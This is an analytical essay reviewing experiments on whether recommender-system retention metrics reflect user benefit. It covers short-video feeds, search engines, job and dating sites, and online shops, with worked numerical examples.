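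If engineers added these answers to the rest of the training data, the clicks and viewing times would outweigh them. Li and colleagues instead used the answers to train a small, separate set of parameters that the behavioural data can't change. These parameters learn to score satisfying videos above unsatisfying ones. A further training step, using a technique borrowed from language-model training, shifts the main ranking model towards the same order. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so the system learns little about videos that people swipe away at once.

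The researchers tested the system for seven days on 5.1% of traffic, in two parts of the service. Seven-day retention rose by 0.042% in one and 0.043% in the other, or about four extra returns for every 10,000. Watch time rose by 0.563% and 0.456%. "Satisfied" answers became more common and "dissatisfied" ones less common.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which Meta asks randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests. According to these ratings, only 48.3% of the videos that Meta's earlier rules had identified as matching a viewer's interests actually matched them. A model trained on the ratings raised this share to 63.2%, and Meta now uses it to move videos up or down the feed. In a test with more than ten million users, total engagement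 rose by 5.2%. Meta says that retention also improved, but gives no figure.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues describe a third experiment in *Retentive Relevance* (2026), another paper from Meta. They asked users in 18 countries whether a video was worth their time, how well it matched their interests, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. They then tried to predict who would return the next day, counting only people who watched more than a minimal number of videos, to exclude those who had opened the app by accident. A model based on each user's recent activity was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about coming back raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

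This result is compatible with Meta's claim that matching interests improves retention. One answer about one video may be a poor predictor of whether someone returns tomorrow, even if improving hundreds of recommendations brings people back. But the result is a problem for using returns as a measure of value, because the question that best predicted returns was the one that asked about them. People may also base their answers on information that isn't in the log, such as a long train journey planned for tomorrow. And they may correctly predict that they will return while wishing they wouldn't, just as a smoker may expect to buy another packet but wish they didn't smoke.

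Bakhshi and colleagues then adjusted the ranking using predictions of how users would answer a question about coming back. Over fourteen days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026 percentage points, so the true increase could have been close to zero.

| Experiment | What users rated | Length of test | Change in users' feedback | Change in returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
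| Li and colleagues | Satisfaction with the video | 7 days | "Satisfied" +0.929% and +0.531%; "dissatisfied" −0.652% and −1.129% | Seven-day retention +0.042% and +0.043% |
| Meta | Match with their interests | Not given | High ratings +5.4%; low ratings −6.84% | "Improved", no figure |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Likelihood of coming back | 14 days | "Not interested" responses −2.6% | Sessions per user +0.03% |

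Giving people more of what they say they value therefore seems to bring them back slightly more often, at least for a week or two. Whether it makes them more satisfied overall is less clear. Cunningham and colleagues report that ranking changes seldom have a detectable effect on satisfaction with a whole service. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on their general well-being.

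These tests also don't show that a company can make people more satisfied by maximising returns. Suppose a video service tests two changes. Better recommendations raise satisfaction by 1% and returns by 0.04%. A counter that resets to zero if the user misses a day raises returns by 0.5% and leaves satisfaction unchanged or slightly lower. The first change fits the pattern in the table exactly, but a company that chose between them by returns would launch the second.

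Some evidence points the other way. When Bakhshi and colleagues trained their system on people's intention to return, users reported fewer videos and expressed less dislike. Pinterest's revised penalty for pictures that people quickly abandoned also reduced hiding and reporting. A recommender optimised for return visits may thus filter out some content that people plainly dislike, though people may still regret time spent on videos they don't report.

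### Changes that lower use before they raise it

Some improvements to a service reduce engagement in the first weeks. The participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally believed that ranking partly by content quality increases long-term retention, although many had found that high-quality posts attracted less engagement. In one of their examples, YouTube demoted videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered after three months, and then rose above a comparison group's. However, YouTube classified the videos itself, so the recovery doesn't show that people who liked tabloid videos felt better served.

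Facebook found a similar pattern when it sent one group of users only their few most relevant notifications. These users visited less at first. The analysts suspected that happier users would eventually use Facebook more, so they kept the test running for a year. According to their account, quoted in the blog post *Analytics at Meta* (2023), the group's use gradually recovered and then overtook the comparison group's, and satisfaction rose.

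This is stronger evidence of benefit than a rise in return visits alone. With fewer notifications, more of the visits must have been unprompted, and the analysts also had a separate measure of satisfaction. A company that judged the change after a month would probably have rejected it.

Two other teams reported in 2022 that they had cut notifications without this early loss. Instagram had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them, but someone who was about to open the app anyway doesn't need a prompt. It began choosing notifications that would make a difference, and Meta (2022) says it sent substantially fewer with no decline in engagement. *Should I send this notification?* (2022) describes a system that estimated the long-term effects of each notification before sending it. The best version sent fewer notifications, and users opened a larger share of them and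 were more likely to use the service on a given day.

People also respond slowly to changes in the number of adverts. Sigerson and colleagues cite Google's experiments with adverts on mobile phones, in which users' learned responses were still growing after many weeks. In a more recent experiment at the music service Pandora, the effects after a year could be more than twice as large as after two months. Cutting adverts reduces a company's revenue immediately, while any gain in loyalty comes later, so short tests tend to favour more adverts.

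A newer experiment shows that a company can try to reduce use and fail. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform's campaign against late-night viewing. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform boosted videos of celebrities urging people to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%, and people kept using the platform more for several weeks after the campaign ended.

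Luo and colleagues think the campaign gave the recommender evidence that some users liked videos of celebrities. It had shown these users few such videos before, so it had little evidence of their interest. After the campaign, it showed them more. In the model of Besbes and colleagues, companies that never try niche items similarly lack evidence of whether users like them. Luo and colleagues describe the result as a better match between content and users' tastes, which may be true, but the campaign aimed to get people to sleep, and by that standard the result was worse.

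### How much a short test can show

Sigerson and colleagues say that experiments typically last between three days and three months. A change to a social media feed can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect builds up along a standard exponential curve, a company will see about 15% of it after one week and 28% after two. The tiny gain in retention at Kuaishou could therefore grow several times larger. It could also shrink, since people sometimes respond to a change mainly because it is new. When Pinterest added badges to its app, daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later fell to 2.5%.

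The experts at the workshop were not very worried about effects that change direction over time. In a review of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft couldn't find any experiment in which a statistically significant result later became significant in the opposite direction. Most companies therefore do reasonably well by using a measure's short-term change to predict its long-term change.

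This is less reassuring about whether return visits reflect benefit. The experts said content quality is one of the areas where reversals are more common, and changes to it are the most likely to separate what tempts people from what they value. A two-month test might also have been too short to catch the reversal that followed when Facebook removed some of its quality rules.

Predicting long-term effects from ordinary records, without an experiment, is riskier still. People with a lot of free time use a service heavily this month and next month, whatever it recommends, so their later use can be wrongly credited to the recommendations. Researchers at Pandora tested a range of statistical methods for correcting such problems against the results of a 21-month experiment. The methods often gave biased answers, and some got the direction of the effect wrong. Pinterest was right to test its signals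 on live traffic before relying on them.

Companies also choose which experiments to publish. Employees wrote most of these accounts, usually to present a system that their company had adopted. Pinterest did describe its failed first penalty, but only alongside the version that worked. Sigerson and colleagues point to a different bias, that reversals get more attention because they are more interesting. We therefore can't tell from the published examples how often training on users' answers fails to bring those users back, or how often a short test gives a misleading result.

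### Users who have left and users yet to come

An A/B test measures a service's current users, who differ from those who have left and from those who will be using it in a few years. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, uses a model to show how this can mislead a company even when a test measures everything correctly. In each period of the model, such as a month, new users arrive and some existing users leave for good. Better recommendations make people less likely to leave, but so do personal circumstances that the company can't see.

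Suppose 1,000 people join a film service each month. Half are film lovers, for whom 75% of recommendations are good, and half are casual viewers, for whom 25% are. The service tests a new algorithm that raises the share of good recommendations to 44% for casual viewers but lowers it to 70% for film lovers. The numbers below come from one of Ma's simulations.

| | Old algorithm | New algorithm, in the test | New algorithm, long run |
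|---|---|---|---|
| Film lovers | 5,330 | 5,330 | 4,490 |
| Casual viewers | 1,780 | 1,780 | 2,370 |
| All users | 7,110 | 7,110 | 6,860 |
| Good recommendations | 62.5% | 63.7% | 61.1% |
| Users leaving each month | 14.1% | 13.6% | 14.6% |

In the test, recommendations improve and fewer people leave, so the company launches the new algorithm. The number of users grows for two months and stays above its old level until the seventh month. But in the long run the service has fewer users and worse recommendations on average. Casual viewers stay 4.7 months instead of 3.6, but film lovers stay 9.0 instead of 10.7, and their loss outweighs the casual viewers' gain.

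Testing the algorithm only on new users wouldn't solve the problem. The new algorithm reduces the share of new users who leave in their first month from 25% to about 21%, so it looks even better than among existing users. The company would have to follow people long enough to see film lovers leaving early. Ma notes that even the 150-day live test that one retention system's developers reported may be too short.

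The same turnover affects companies' training data. Under the old algorithm, casual viewers make up half of new users but only a quarter of those using the service at any given time, because most of them soon leave. A company that trains its next recommender on the current log will therefore learn mainly from people who are already well served by the existing one.

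## Experiments in search, job matching and dating

An outsider can often check whether a search engine gave the right answer, whether a job seeker found work or whether two people became a couple, whereas only the viewer can say whether an evening of videos was worth the time. Studies of search, job and dating services can therefore compare return visits with users' success. Job and dating sites are also a harder test of retention as a measure of success, because users who succeed may no longer need the service.

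### A bug that raised revenue

Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012) report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that a bug in an experiment gave some users of Bing, Microsoft's search engine, very poor results. The main long-term goals of Bing's executives included raising its share of all searches and its revenue per search. Among users affected by the bug, distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. If Microsoft had judged the experiment by these figures, it would have made the bug permanent.

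People whose first search failed had to search again. The adverts also looked more useful next to bad results, so people clicked on them more often. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

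A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose people normally have ten sessions a month with two queries in each, or 20 queries in total. If worse results raise queries per session to 2.4 and reduce sessions to 9.5, total queries rise 14% to 22.8, even though people come back 5% less often.

The number of users isn't a useful measure in an experiment, because the designers decide how many people go into each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a fall can mean that people found their answers sooner or gave up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore recommend reducing them only as long as people still complete their tasks. They call sessions per user the key measure to increase, because satisfied users come back more often, and Bing made it central to how it judged experiments.

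Search suits this measure because it meets most of the conditions under which a return signals benefit, including a recurring need and real alternatives.

A company can also use engagement measures to limit how it pursues revenue. In one test described in Bing (2013), extra links inside adverts raised revenue but worsened the engagement measures, probably because the links took up space on the page. Bing made room by showing fewer adverts per search, and the links still brought in tens of millions of dollars a year without harming those measures.

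### How long people take to react

The account of the bug gives no figure for sessions per user, so it doesn't show that worse results drive people away. Song, Shi and Fu (2013) tested whether they do in *Evaluating and Predicting User Engagement Change with Degraded Search Relevance*. For 47 days in early 2011, a large search engine deliberately gave about half of 2.2 million American users an older, less accurate ranking. People in this group who searched for "yahoo email", for example, no longer got the page they wanted as the first result.

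The share of queries that led to a click and a stay of more than 30 seconds fell immediately, and the number of different queries per session rose from 3.57 to 3.66 on the first day. Sessions per user, however, rose for three days before gradually declining, and the decline took almost two weeks to become statistically significant. A company that ran the test for only three days might have concluded that people preferred the worse ranking.

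The early rise may have been chance, but it could also come from how the company counts sessions. It counts two sessions when someone gives up on a search and tries again for the same answer an hour later.

Over the whole test, people with the worse ranking used the search engine on an average of 4.500 days, compared with 4.515 for the others. This is good evidence that quality affects return visits, because the company assigned people at random and changed only the ranking. But the difference was only 0.3%, and there was no sign that more people had stopped using the search engine altogether. One reason the effect was small is that many searches still had the same first few results, which are the ones people usually look at.

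Song and colleagues also suggest that people may have kept coming back but brought easier questions, taking the hard ones to another search engine. If so, a count of visits would understate the damage.

### Leaving without a click

Measures of success that require a click miss some successful searches. Someone who searches for "1 USD in GBP" can read the exchange rate on the results page and leave. Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009), in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search*, call this *good abandonment*, where the results page meets the user's need without a click or another search. Search companies at first treated abandoned searches as a sign of dissatisfaction. According to Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*, the category of good abandonment arose as search engines began to provide answers themselves.

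Three Google researchers examined 3,600 abandoned queries from the United States, Japan and China. They judged from the wording of each query whether an ideal results page could have answered it. The answerable share ranged from 19% for computer searches in Japan to 55% for phone searches in the United States, and was higher on phones in all three countries. These figures are upper limits on the share Google actually answered, because its results page didn't always contain the answer. The page clearly or possibly answered 56% of the answerable computer queries and 70% of the answerable phone queries. It didn't answer a query about the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport, for example.

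A search engine that maximised clicks could get more of them by hiding answers, such as an exchange rate, that users could otherwise read on the results page. If it maximised abandonment (searches that end without a click), it could score well by returning results so bad that people gave up. Engineers therefore need to distinguish good abandonment, when users leave with an answer, from bad abandonment, especially now that AI-written answers appear above the links.

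### Comparing success with return visits

Researchers at Microsoft have developed such a method and checked it against return visits. Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, began by having trained judges watch recordings of complete search sessions and mark each search as a success or a failure. The judges considered 53% of the searches without a click successful, and 6.5% of those with a click unsuccessful. (The sample contained extra sessions of kinds that are hard to interpret, so these are not typical rates.)

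The researchers then trained a model to predict the judges' verdicts from signals the company can record for everyone, such as scrolling, time on the page and rephrased queries. A long pause on the results page suggests that someone is reading an answer if they then leave, but suggests difficulty if they scroll far down and rephrase their query. The *Session Success Rate* is the share of a session's searches that the model classes as successful. A session with two failures followed by a success scores one third.

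For searches without a click, the model distinguished successes from failures with 68% accuracy when the two counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. It would often be wrong about an individual search, but it can still be useful for comparing two large groups of searches if it makes the same kinds of mistakes in both.

Hwang and colleagues compared the measure with sessions per user in 12 experiments. In all of them, sessions per user had changed significantly.

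| What the experiment changed | Both measures moved the same way | No significant change in success rate | They moved in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking or presentation of results | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Other features | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Both measures changed significantly in eight experiments, and they moved in the same direction in seven of them. If their directions were unrelated, they would match in at least seven of eight experiments about 3.5% of the time. The judges assessed what happened during a session, not whether the person came back the next week, so the result supports the idea that people return more to a search engine that answers their questions.

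However, the evidence mainly concerns changes to search results. In the five other experiments, which included changes to the interface and to how Bing makes money, the measures agreed only once. A change to a page's layout might bring people back more often without making any search more successful.

Choosing only experiments in which sessions per user changed also leaves out the most common case, in which they don't. Across about 4,000 other experiments, the success rate changed significantly about 2.5 times as often as sessions per user. Companies value this sensitivity, partly because running a test for longer doesn't always help. Kohavi and colleagues found that the margin of error for several of Bing's key measures didn't shrink as a test went on. But a measure that changes more often isn't necessarily more accurate, and when sessions per user don't change, they can't be used to confirm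 a change in the success rate.

The success rate made some decisions more cautious. One new ranking increased clicks but reduced predicted good abandonment, with no significant improvement overall. Another reduced clicks but increased good abandonment. In both cases the engineers investigated further instead of immediately launching or rejecting the change.

Hwang and colleagues warn that their comparisons don't prove that either measure identifies satisfaction. The judges inferred success from behaviour without asking the searchers. A satisfied searcher may also have a wrong answer. Suppose a search engine gives someone the wrong dose for a medicine. The person reads it, leaves without a click and returns the next day with another question. Both measures could count this as a success, and only someone who checked the dose would find the mistake.

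### A job site that tried to keep its candidates

On Wantedly Visit, a Japanese job site, recruiters see a list of recommended candidates and can send them messages called scouts. Wantedly used to rank candidates by the probability of a match, which was the chance that the recruiter would send a scout multiplied by the chance that the candidate would reply. This maximised the expected number of matches, but the most sought-after candidates got most of the attention. People with very few recent matches were much more likely to stop using the site, while extra matches made little difference for people who already had several.

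*Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable* (Ute, Ichimura and Saito, 2026) tested a ranking designed to retain more candidates. It raised the scores of candidates who had recently received fewer than three scouts and had a reasonable chance of matching with the recruiter. The increase shrank each time a candidate appeared near the top of a recruiter's list, so that the ranking didn't overexpose a new group.

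The test ran from 10 November to 8 December 2025, with about 3,000 recruiters in each group. The researchers looked at candidates who had logged in during the previous four weeks and whom at least one of these recruiters had seen. They counted candidates as lost if they didn't log in during the test.

The odds of churn were 4.3% lower with the new ranking (odds ratio 0.957). If 30% of candidates would otherwise have left, this would reduce the share to about 29%. The p-value was 0.128, so a ranking with no effect would produce a difference at least this large in about 13% of such tests. The result is compatible with anything from a 10% reduction in the odds to a 1% increase.

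The estimate was more favourable for candidates whom no recruiter had seen in the previous four weeks (0.845) than for those with more than 20 appearances (1.013). This pattern would be expected if the method worked, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Total matches were 5.4% higher, which was also not significant, and there was no evidence that more companies left.

The test's design made an effect hard to detect. Wantedly assigned recruiters to the two groups but counted churn among candidates, and recruiters from both groups saw many of the same candidates. About 14,000 of the roughly 20,000 candidates in each group were also in the other, which pulls the estimate towards no difference. Among candidates who were in only one group, the odds ratio was slightly lower, at 0.948, but the smaller sample made it less certain. The new ranking also influenced which candidates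 recruiters saw, so the groups may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments missed.

A more basic problem is that the churn measure records only inactivity, so someone who gets a job and stops logging in counts as lost. The following example of how this could affect a result assumes that everyone who gets a job stops logging in, and that 30% of the others do too.

| Hires per 1,000 candidates | Others who stop logging in | Total churn |
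|---|---|---|
| 20 | 294 | 31.4% |
| 50 | 285 | 33.5% |
| 100 | 270 | 37.0% |

A change that doubled hires from 50 to 100 would look harmful, with an odds ratio of about 1.17. One that cut hires to 20 would look like a success, with an odds ratio of 0.91, better than the one Wantedly measured. Fewer hires probably don't explain Wantedly's result, since matches didn't fall and few people find a job within four weeks of a first message. But the published results don't include hires, so they can't rule it out.

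The link between matches and staying may also be misleading. Someone who has already accepted a job elsewhere stops replying to scouts and soon stops logging in. They have few matches because they are leaving, and more matches wouldn't keep them. Ute and colleagues acknowledge that their data on matches doesn't establish cause and effect.

### Jobs people like and jobs they can get

A public employment service has little reason to see a user finding a job as a loss. For *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) worked with the French national service, France Travail, to compare ways of recommending vacancies. They argue that a good recommendation depends on both how much a person would like the job and how likely they are to get it.

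In their model, applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so people apply only if a job is attractive enough to justify the risk. An application therefore shows that a job was worth trying for, but not by how much. The model estimates this from how likely someone is to apply, on the assumption that people apply more often for jobs they like more. Up to a constant, the value of recommending a vacancy is

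value = p × [−log(1 − a)]

where a is the probability that the person applies and p is the probability that they get the job if they do. The numbers below are invented to show how different objectives can favour different jobs. The last column is multiplied by 100.

| Vacancy | Chance of applying, a | Chance of success, p | Chance of a hire, a × p | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Museum curator | 60% | 1% | 0.60% | 0.92 |
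| Magazine editor | 50% | 2% | 1.00% | 1.39 |
| Office manager | 18% | 6% | 1.08% | 1.19 |
| Call-centre agent | 10% | 9% | 0.90% | 0.95 |

A system that maximised applications would recommend the curator's job, which this person would love but almost certainly won't get. One that maximised hires would recommend the office manager's job. The model recommends the editor's job, because the person would like it enough to make up for a slightly lower chance of being hired.

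In the first experiment, in March 2022, the researchers emailed 102,314 job seekers in one region, and 18,947 took part. Each participant saw ten vacancies. One system ranked jobs by how well they fitted the person's stated criteria, such as occupation, location and pay, while another ranked them by the predicted chance of a hire. On average, the job that the hiring system ranked first came 2,027th in the ranking by stated criteria.

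Three other systems combined hiring prospects with the person's stated criteria. The most successful one discarded the half of the vacancies with the poorest hiring prospects and ranked the rest by the person's criteria. Its recommendations got the highest ratings, and people clicked on about 4.8% of them, compared with 4.2% for the ranking by stated criteria alone. People also applied somewhat more often, but the evidence for this was weak. The whole experiment led to only three recorded hires.

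The ranking by stated criteria received the lowest ratings of the five rankings. People may care about things the form didn't ask about, or they may dislike seeing jobs they have no realistic chance of getting.

In the second experiment, in June 2023, 30,973 of the 150,000 people contacted took part. It included a system trained to predict applications and another, Vadore.2, that predicted hires but also took account of people's criteria and their likelihood of applying. Both roughly doubled the application rate compared with the ranking by stated criteria. A mixture of Vadore.2 and that ranking led to about three times as many hires as the ranking alone, but hires were so rare that this result was only weakly significant.

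Bied and colleagues then used their model to estimate how much each system benefited job seekers. Vadore.2 came close to the best possible ranking and the system that predicted applications was not far behind, so ranking by behaviour was only slightly worse than ranking by estimated benefit. The gap was small partly because people applied for fewer than 1% of the vacancies they saw. When applications are that rare, ranking vacancies by the formula gives almost the same order as ranking them by the chance of a hire. The researchers warn that the gap could be much larger where recommendations strongly affect whether people apply.

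These estimates of benefit depend on the model, which assumes that people know their chances of getting each job. The model also leaves out competition between applicants, although a vacancy becomes harder to get if the system recommends it to hundreds of people. Everyone in the experiments received recommendations of some kind, so the results can't show whether any of the systems helped people find work sooner than they would have without recommendations.

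The French researchers could see some of what happened after people applied for jobs, because caseworkers record hires and employers must declare them. A private job site would have to ask departing users whether they had found work, or obtain similar records.

### Spreading matches on a dating site

Dating sites face the same imbalance as Wantedly. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, proposes an algorithm called Matching for Retention, or MRet. It estimates a *retention curve* for each user, which shows how their probability of staying on the site changes with the number of matches they get. In data from a large Japanese dating site, the first few matches seem to make the most difference to whether users stay.

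Suppose that everyone has the following curve:

| Matches so far | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of returning next month | 40% | 60% | 70% | 75% | 77% |

Carl has one match, and the site can show him either Ana, who has three, or Beth, who has none. He has a 50% chance of matching with Ana and a 30% chance of matching with Beth. A site that maximised matches would show him Ana. MRet adds up the expected gains in retention for both people:

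- Ana: 0.5 × 10 points for Carl + 0.5 × 2 points for Ana = 6 points
- Beth: 0.3 × 10 points for Carl + 0.3 × 20 points for Beth = 9 points

MRet shows Beth to Carl. He is less likely to get a match this time, but Beth has much more to gain from one. In this case, optimising for retention helps someone the site would otherwise neglect.

Finding the best list of several people by this rule would take too much computation, so MRet scores each candidate separately and sorts them by score. In a small test with 20 people on each side, this worked almost as well as checking every possible list.

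In a simulation with 1,000 users on each side, MRet retained more people than the alternatives, although it produced only about 70% as many matches as a system that maximised matches. That system retained hardly more users than random recommendations did, because so many of its matches went to people who already had plenty. A system designed to share attention fairly also retained fewer people than MRet, because it ignored how many matches each person needed to stay.

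Another simulation used records from the Japanese site. Matches were much rarer there, and both the fair system and random recommendations did badly. Maximising matches worked better, but MRet again had the highest retention. The researchers had to estimate how people would have responded to profiles they never saw, and they calculated the retention curves from average behaviour within groups of similar users. These results don't show that MRet would keep more people on a live site, or that the people it kept would be happier.

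### When retention would favour withholding a match

MRet counts matches without considering where they lead. Suppose that a site could also predict which matches would become lasting relationships. Carl and Dana each have one match, so each has a 60% chance of returning next month. A second match would normally raise this to 70%, but if they became a couple, it would fall to 10%. With a 30% chance of a lasting relationship, each person's chance of returning would be

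0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 70% = 52%

The site would retain more users by keeping Carl and Dana apart. It would retain even more by introducing each of them to someone pleasant but unsuitable, which would raise their chances of returning to 70%. With these numbers, any introduction with more than a one-in-six chance of leading to a lasting relationship would lower retention. For two people with no matches, the threshold would be 40%, because they are more likely to leave if nothing happens.

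MRet doesn't make this calculation, because its curves depend on the number of matches, not on who they are with. It might still learn something similar by accident if people with certain profiles tended to find partners quickly and leave. Their curves would eventually turn downwards, and the algorithm would stop giving them matches. On the Japanese site, people with more matches were on average more likely to return the next month, so departing couples did not dominate the figures. But new couples may keep opening the app for more than a month, and the most active users may get more matches because they log in more.

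Economists disagree about whether dating companies have a reason to withhold good matches. *Price of Anarchy in Algorithmic Matching of Romantic Partners* (2019) argues that they do, because stable couples leave fewer single people to use the site, and users can't tell whether a better match was available. In its model, competition between sites brings their interests closer to those of their users, because a site that withholds good matches risks losing people to one that doesn't.

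*Optimal Platforms for Search and Matching* (2025) concludes that, under certain conditions, a company that maximises revenue has no incentive to keep people single for longer, even if it collects fees only from people who are still unmatched. One plausible explanation is that people will pay more for a service that works, so a higher price can make up for their shorter stay. If better matching let the company double its price but halved the time people stayed, revenue per customer would be unchanged, but the retention figures of a team whose target is monthly logins would look much worse.

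None of these studies documents a dating or job site that withholds lasting matches. The two economic models concern incentives, and the Wantedly and MRet researchers were trying to create matches for people who had few. Visit records alone would not show whether a site withholds matches, because a site that is bad at matching people and one that holds back its best matches would both have users who stay single and keep returning. Stronger evidence would be a company's own test showing that a ranking led to more lasting relationships, and a record that managers rejected that ranking because fewer people came back.

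## Shops and streaming services: sales, margins and subscriptions

Because shoppers pay for what they choose, economists can estimate their benefit as *consumer surplus*, which is what a purchase is worth to the buyer minus its price. A shop that sells more will often also raise consumer surplus, since people seldom buy things they don't want. But the shop earns its margin, the price minus its costs, even if another product would have suited the buyer better.

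### Ranking by profit

Suppose a customer needs a suitcase, and the shop can put one of two at the top of the page.

| | Plain suitcase | Branded suitcase |
|---|---|---|
| Price | £60 | £80 |
| Worth to the customer | £90 | £85 |
| Customer's gain from buying it | £30 | £5 |
| Chance of purchase if it ranks first | 10% | 6% |
| Shop's margin | £6 | £20 |
| Expected profit (chance × margin) | £0.60 | £1.20 |

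A shop that ranks by expected profit will put the branded suitcase first, although the customer would gain six times as much from the plain one. Ranking by number of sales or by revenue (£6.00 against £4.80) would put the plain suitcase first, so the conflict here comes from the difference in margins.

The shop may also care about what the customer buys later. A ranking that takes this into account would score each product as

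score = p × (m + Δr × F)

where p is the chance of a purchase, m is the margin, Δr is the change that the purchase makes to the customer's chance of coming back, and F is the later profit from a customer who does. Suppose that F is £50, that the plain suitcase would raise the chance of coming back by 20 percentage points, and that the branded one would leave it unchanged. The plain suitcase then scores 10% × (£6 + £10) = £1.60, against £1.20 for the branded one, and the order reverses. It does so whenever the plain suitcase raises the chance by more than 12 points.

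If the customer buys little else and F is only £20, the plain suitcase scores £1.00 and stays in second place. It also stays second if the shop counts only this quarter's profit, because loyalty takes time to raise profit, as it does when a service cuts its adverts. If the customer never learns that the plain suitcase was better value, it earns the shop no extra loyalty.

In *Testing the impact of algorithmic rankings on consumer choice*, a trial for the British government, Human and Jones (2024) measured how much the order of a list can affect what people choose. They asked 8,009 people what they wanted from headphones and what they would pay, then sent them to a simulated shop with 432 products. The researchers scored every product against each person's answers and checked who chose the highest-scoring one.

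| How the shop ranked products | Chose the best-scoring product | Average spending compared with that product's price |
|---|---|---|
| By preferences and value for money | 19% | £3.41 more |
| To raise spending, with some regard for preferences | 6.6% | £7.96 more |
| To raise spending, going by household income | 1.5% | £17.17 more |
| At random | 2.6% | £15.60 less |

The ranking by preferences had an advantage because the researchers judged success by the same score it used. Participants also only said what they would buy. Still, a ranking designed to raise spending helped people more than a random one if it took some account of their preferences.

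### Personalised rankings in a real shop

In *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, Morozov, Donnelly and Kanodia (2023) asked whether real customers gain from a ranking that also serves the shop's profits. They used a large experiment in which an online retailer showed some customers personalised rankings and others a uniform list of bestsellers. (*The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, the Netflix study, identifies the retailer as Wayfair, an American furniture shop.) Customers who saw personalised rankings searched and bought more.

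More searching is as ambiguous here as it was on Bing, so *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* estimates a model of how customers search and uses it to calculate consumer surplus. The paper also uses the model to infer the retailer's objective from the rankings. If profitable products rank higher than their appeal to customers can explain, the algorithm must be giving some weight to profit. The paper finds that the algorithm did give weight to profit, but that personalisation still increased consumer surplus substantially. Uğurel and Yabe (2026) report in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* that the gains were uneven.

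Another experiment at Wayfair gives a better idea of who benefits. Korganbekova and Zuber (2024), in *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, compared personalised rankings with bestseller lists over two years and nine million customers. Customers shown personalised rankings were 10% less likely to send a product back and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Sending furniture back is a nuisance, so the fall in returned products is good evidence that purchases suited customers better.

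Better purchases may also explain why more customers bought again, but the experiment can't confirm this because the rankings stayed personalised on later visits. That made the next purchase easier too, whatever customers thought of the last one.

Korganbekova, an academic, and Zuber, who works at Wayfair, then simulated what would happen if a browser erased people's browsing history after seven days without activity. The average benefit to consumers fell from $25 to $18, and price-sensitive customers lost the most. Personalisation helped small and niche sellers, whose products were 15% more likely to appear near the top of a personalised page than of a bestseller list.

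However, a bestseller list is a low standard, and beating it doesn't show how much more customers would have gained if the shop had ignored its margins. Greminger (2022) comes closer to measuring this by building separate rankings to maximise revenue, transactions and consumer welfare. Each improved on the existing ranking on all three measures, and the trade-offs between them were limited. This fits the suitcase example, where the product that was better for the customer also did better on revenue and number of sales. It is less reassuring about profit, on which the other product did better.

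Sellers may also have less need to compete on price when the ranking shows every customer products that suit them. Carnegie Mellon University describes research that found that, when sellers use pricing algorithms, personalised rankings may then bring consumers no benefit, even if everyone pays the same price for the same product.

Morozov and colleagues argue that retailers may have an incentive to personalise in the customer's interest, because doing so helps them keep customers and grow in the long run. In the formula above, Δr × F would then be large. Their results are consistent with this, but a shop that cared only about today's sales would also show people things they wanted to buy.

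### Paid placement and own brands

A seller's fee can undo the effect of counting future purchases. If the shop in the example counts them, the plain suitcase leads by £1.60 to £1.20. But if the maker of the branded suitcase offers the shop 50p each time it appears first, its score rises to £1.70 and it returns to the top, even though neither the suitcases nor the customer has changed.

For *Sponsored is the New Organic*, Dash, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) ran 4,800 searches across Amazon's sites in four countries. Some products that ranked below 100th in the organic (unpaid) results appeared as adverts above the first organic result. In most cases, the top adverts cost more and were of poorer quality than the top organic results.

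*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) also found that sponsored products had lower ratings, fewer reviews and fewer recent sales than organic ones in the same positions. Many may be new products whose sellers are paying to get noticed, so the paper is cautious about concluding that they are of poorer quality. Some buyers will be glad to discover them, as the fans in Besbes and colleagues' model would be glad of a niche item.

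A shop can also favour its own brands, which is known as *self-preferencing*. The evidence on whether Amazon does this is mixed. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, used a browser extension to record real searches and found that Amazon's brands ranked higher than similar products. This advantage was 30% to 60% as large as the advantage for sponsored products. *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms* (2023) found no evidence that organic results favoured the Amazon Basics brand. Amazon may promote its brands partly through adverts instead. *Auditing the Grid-Based Placement of Private Label Products* (2024) found that both Amazon and the Indian shop Flipkart promote their own brands in sponsored slots, Amazon considerably more so.

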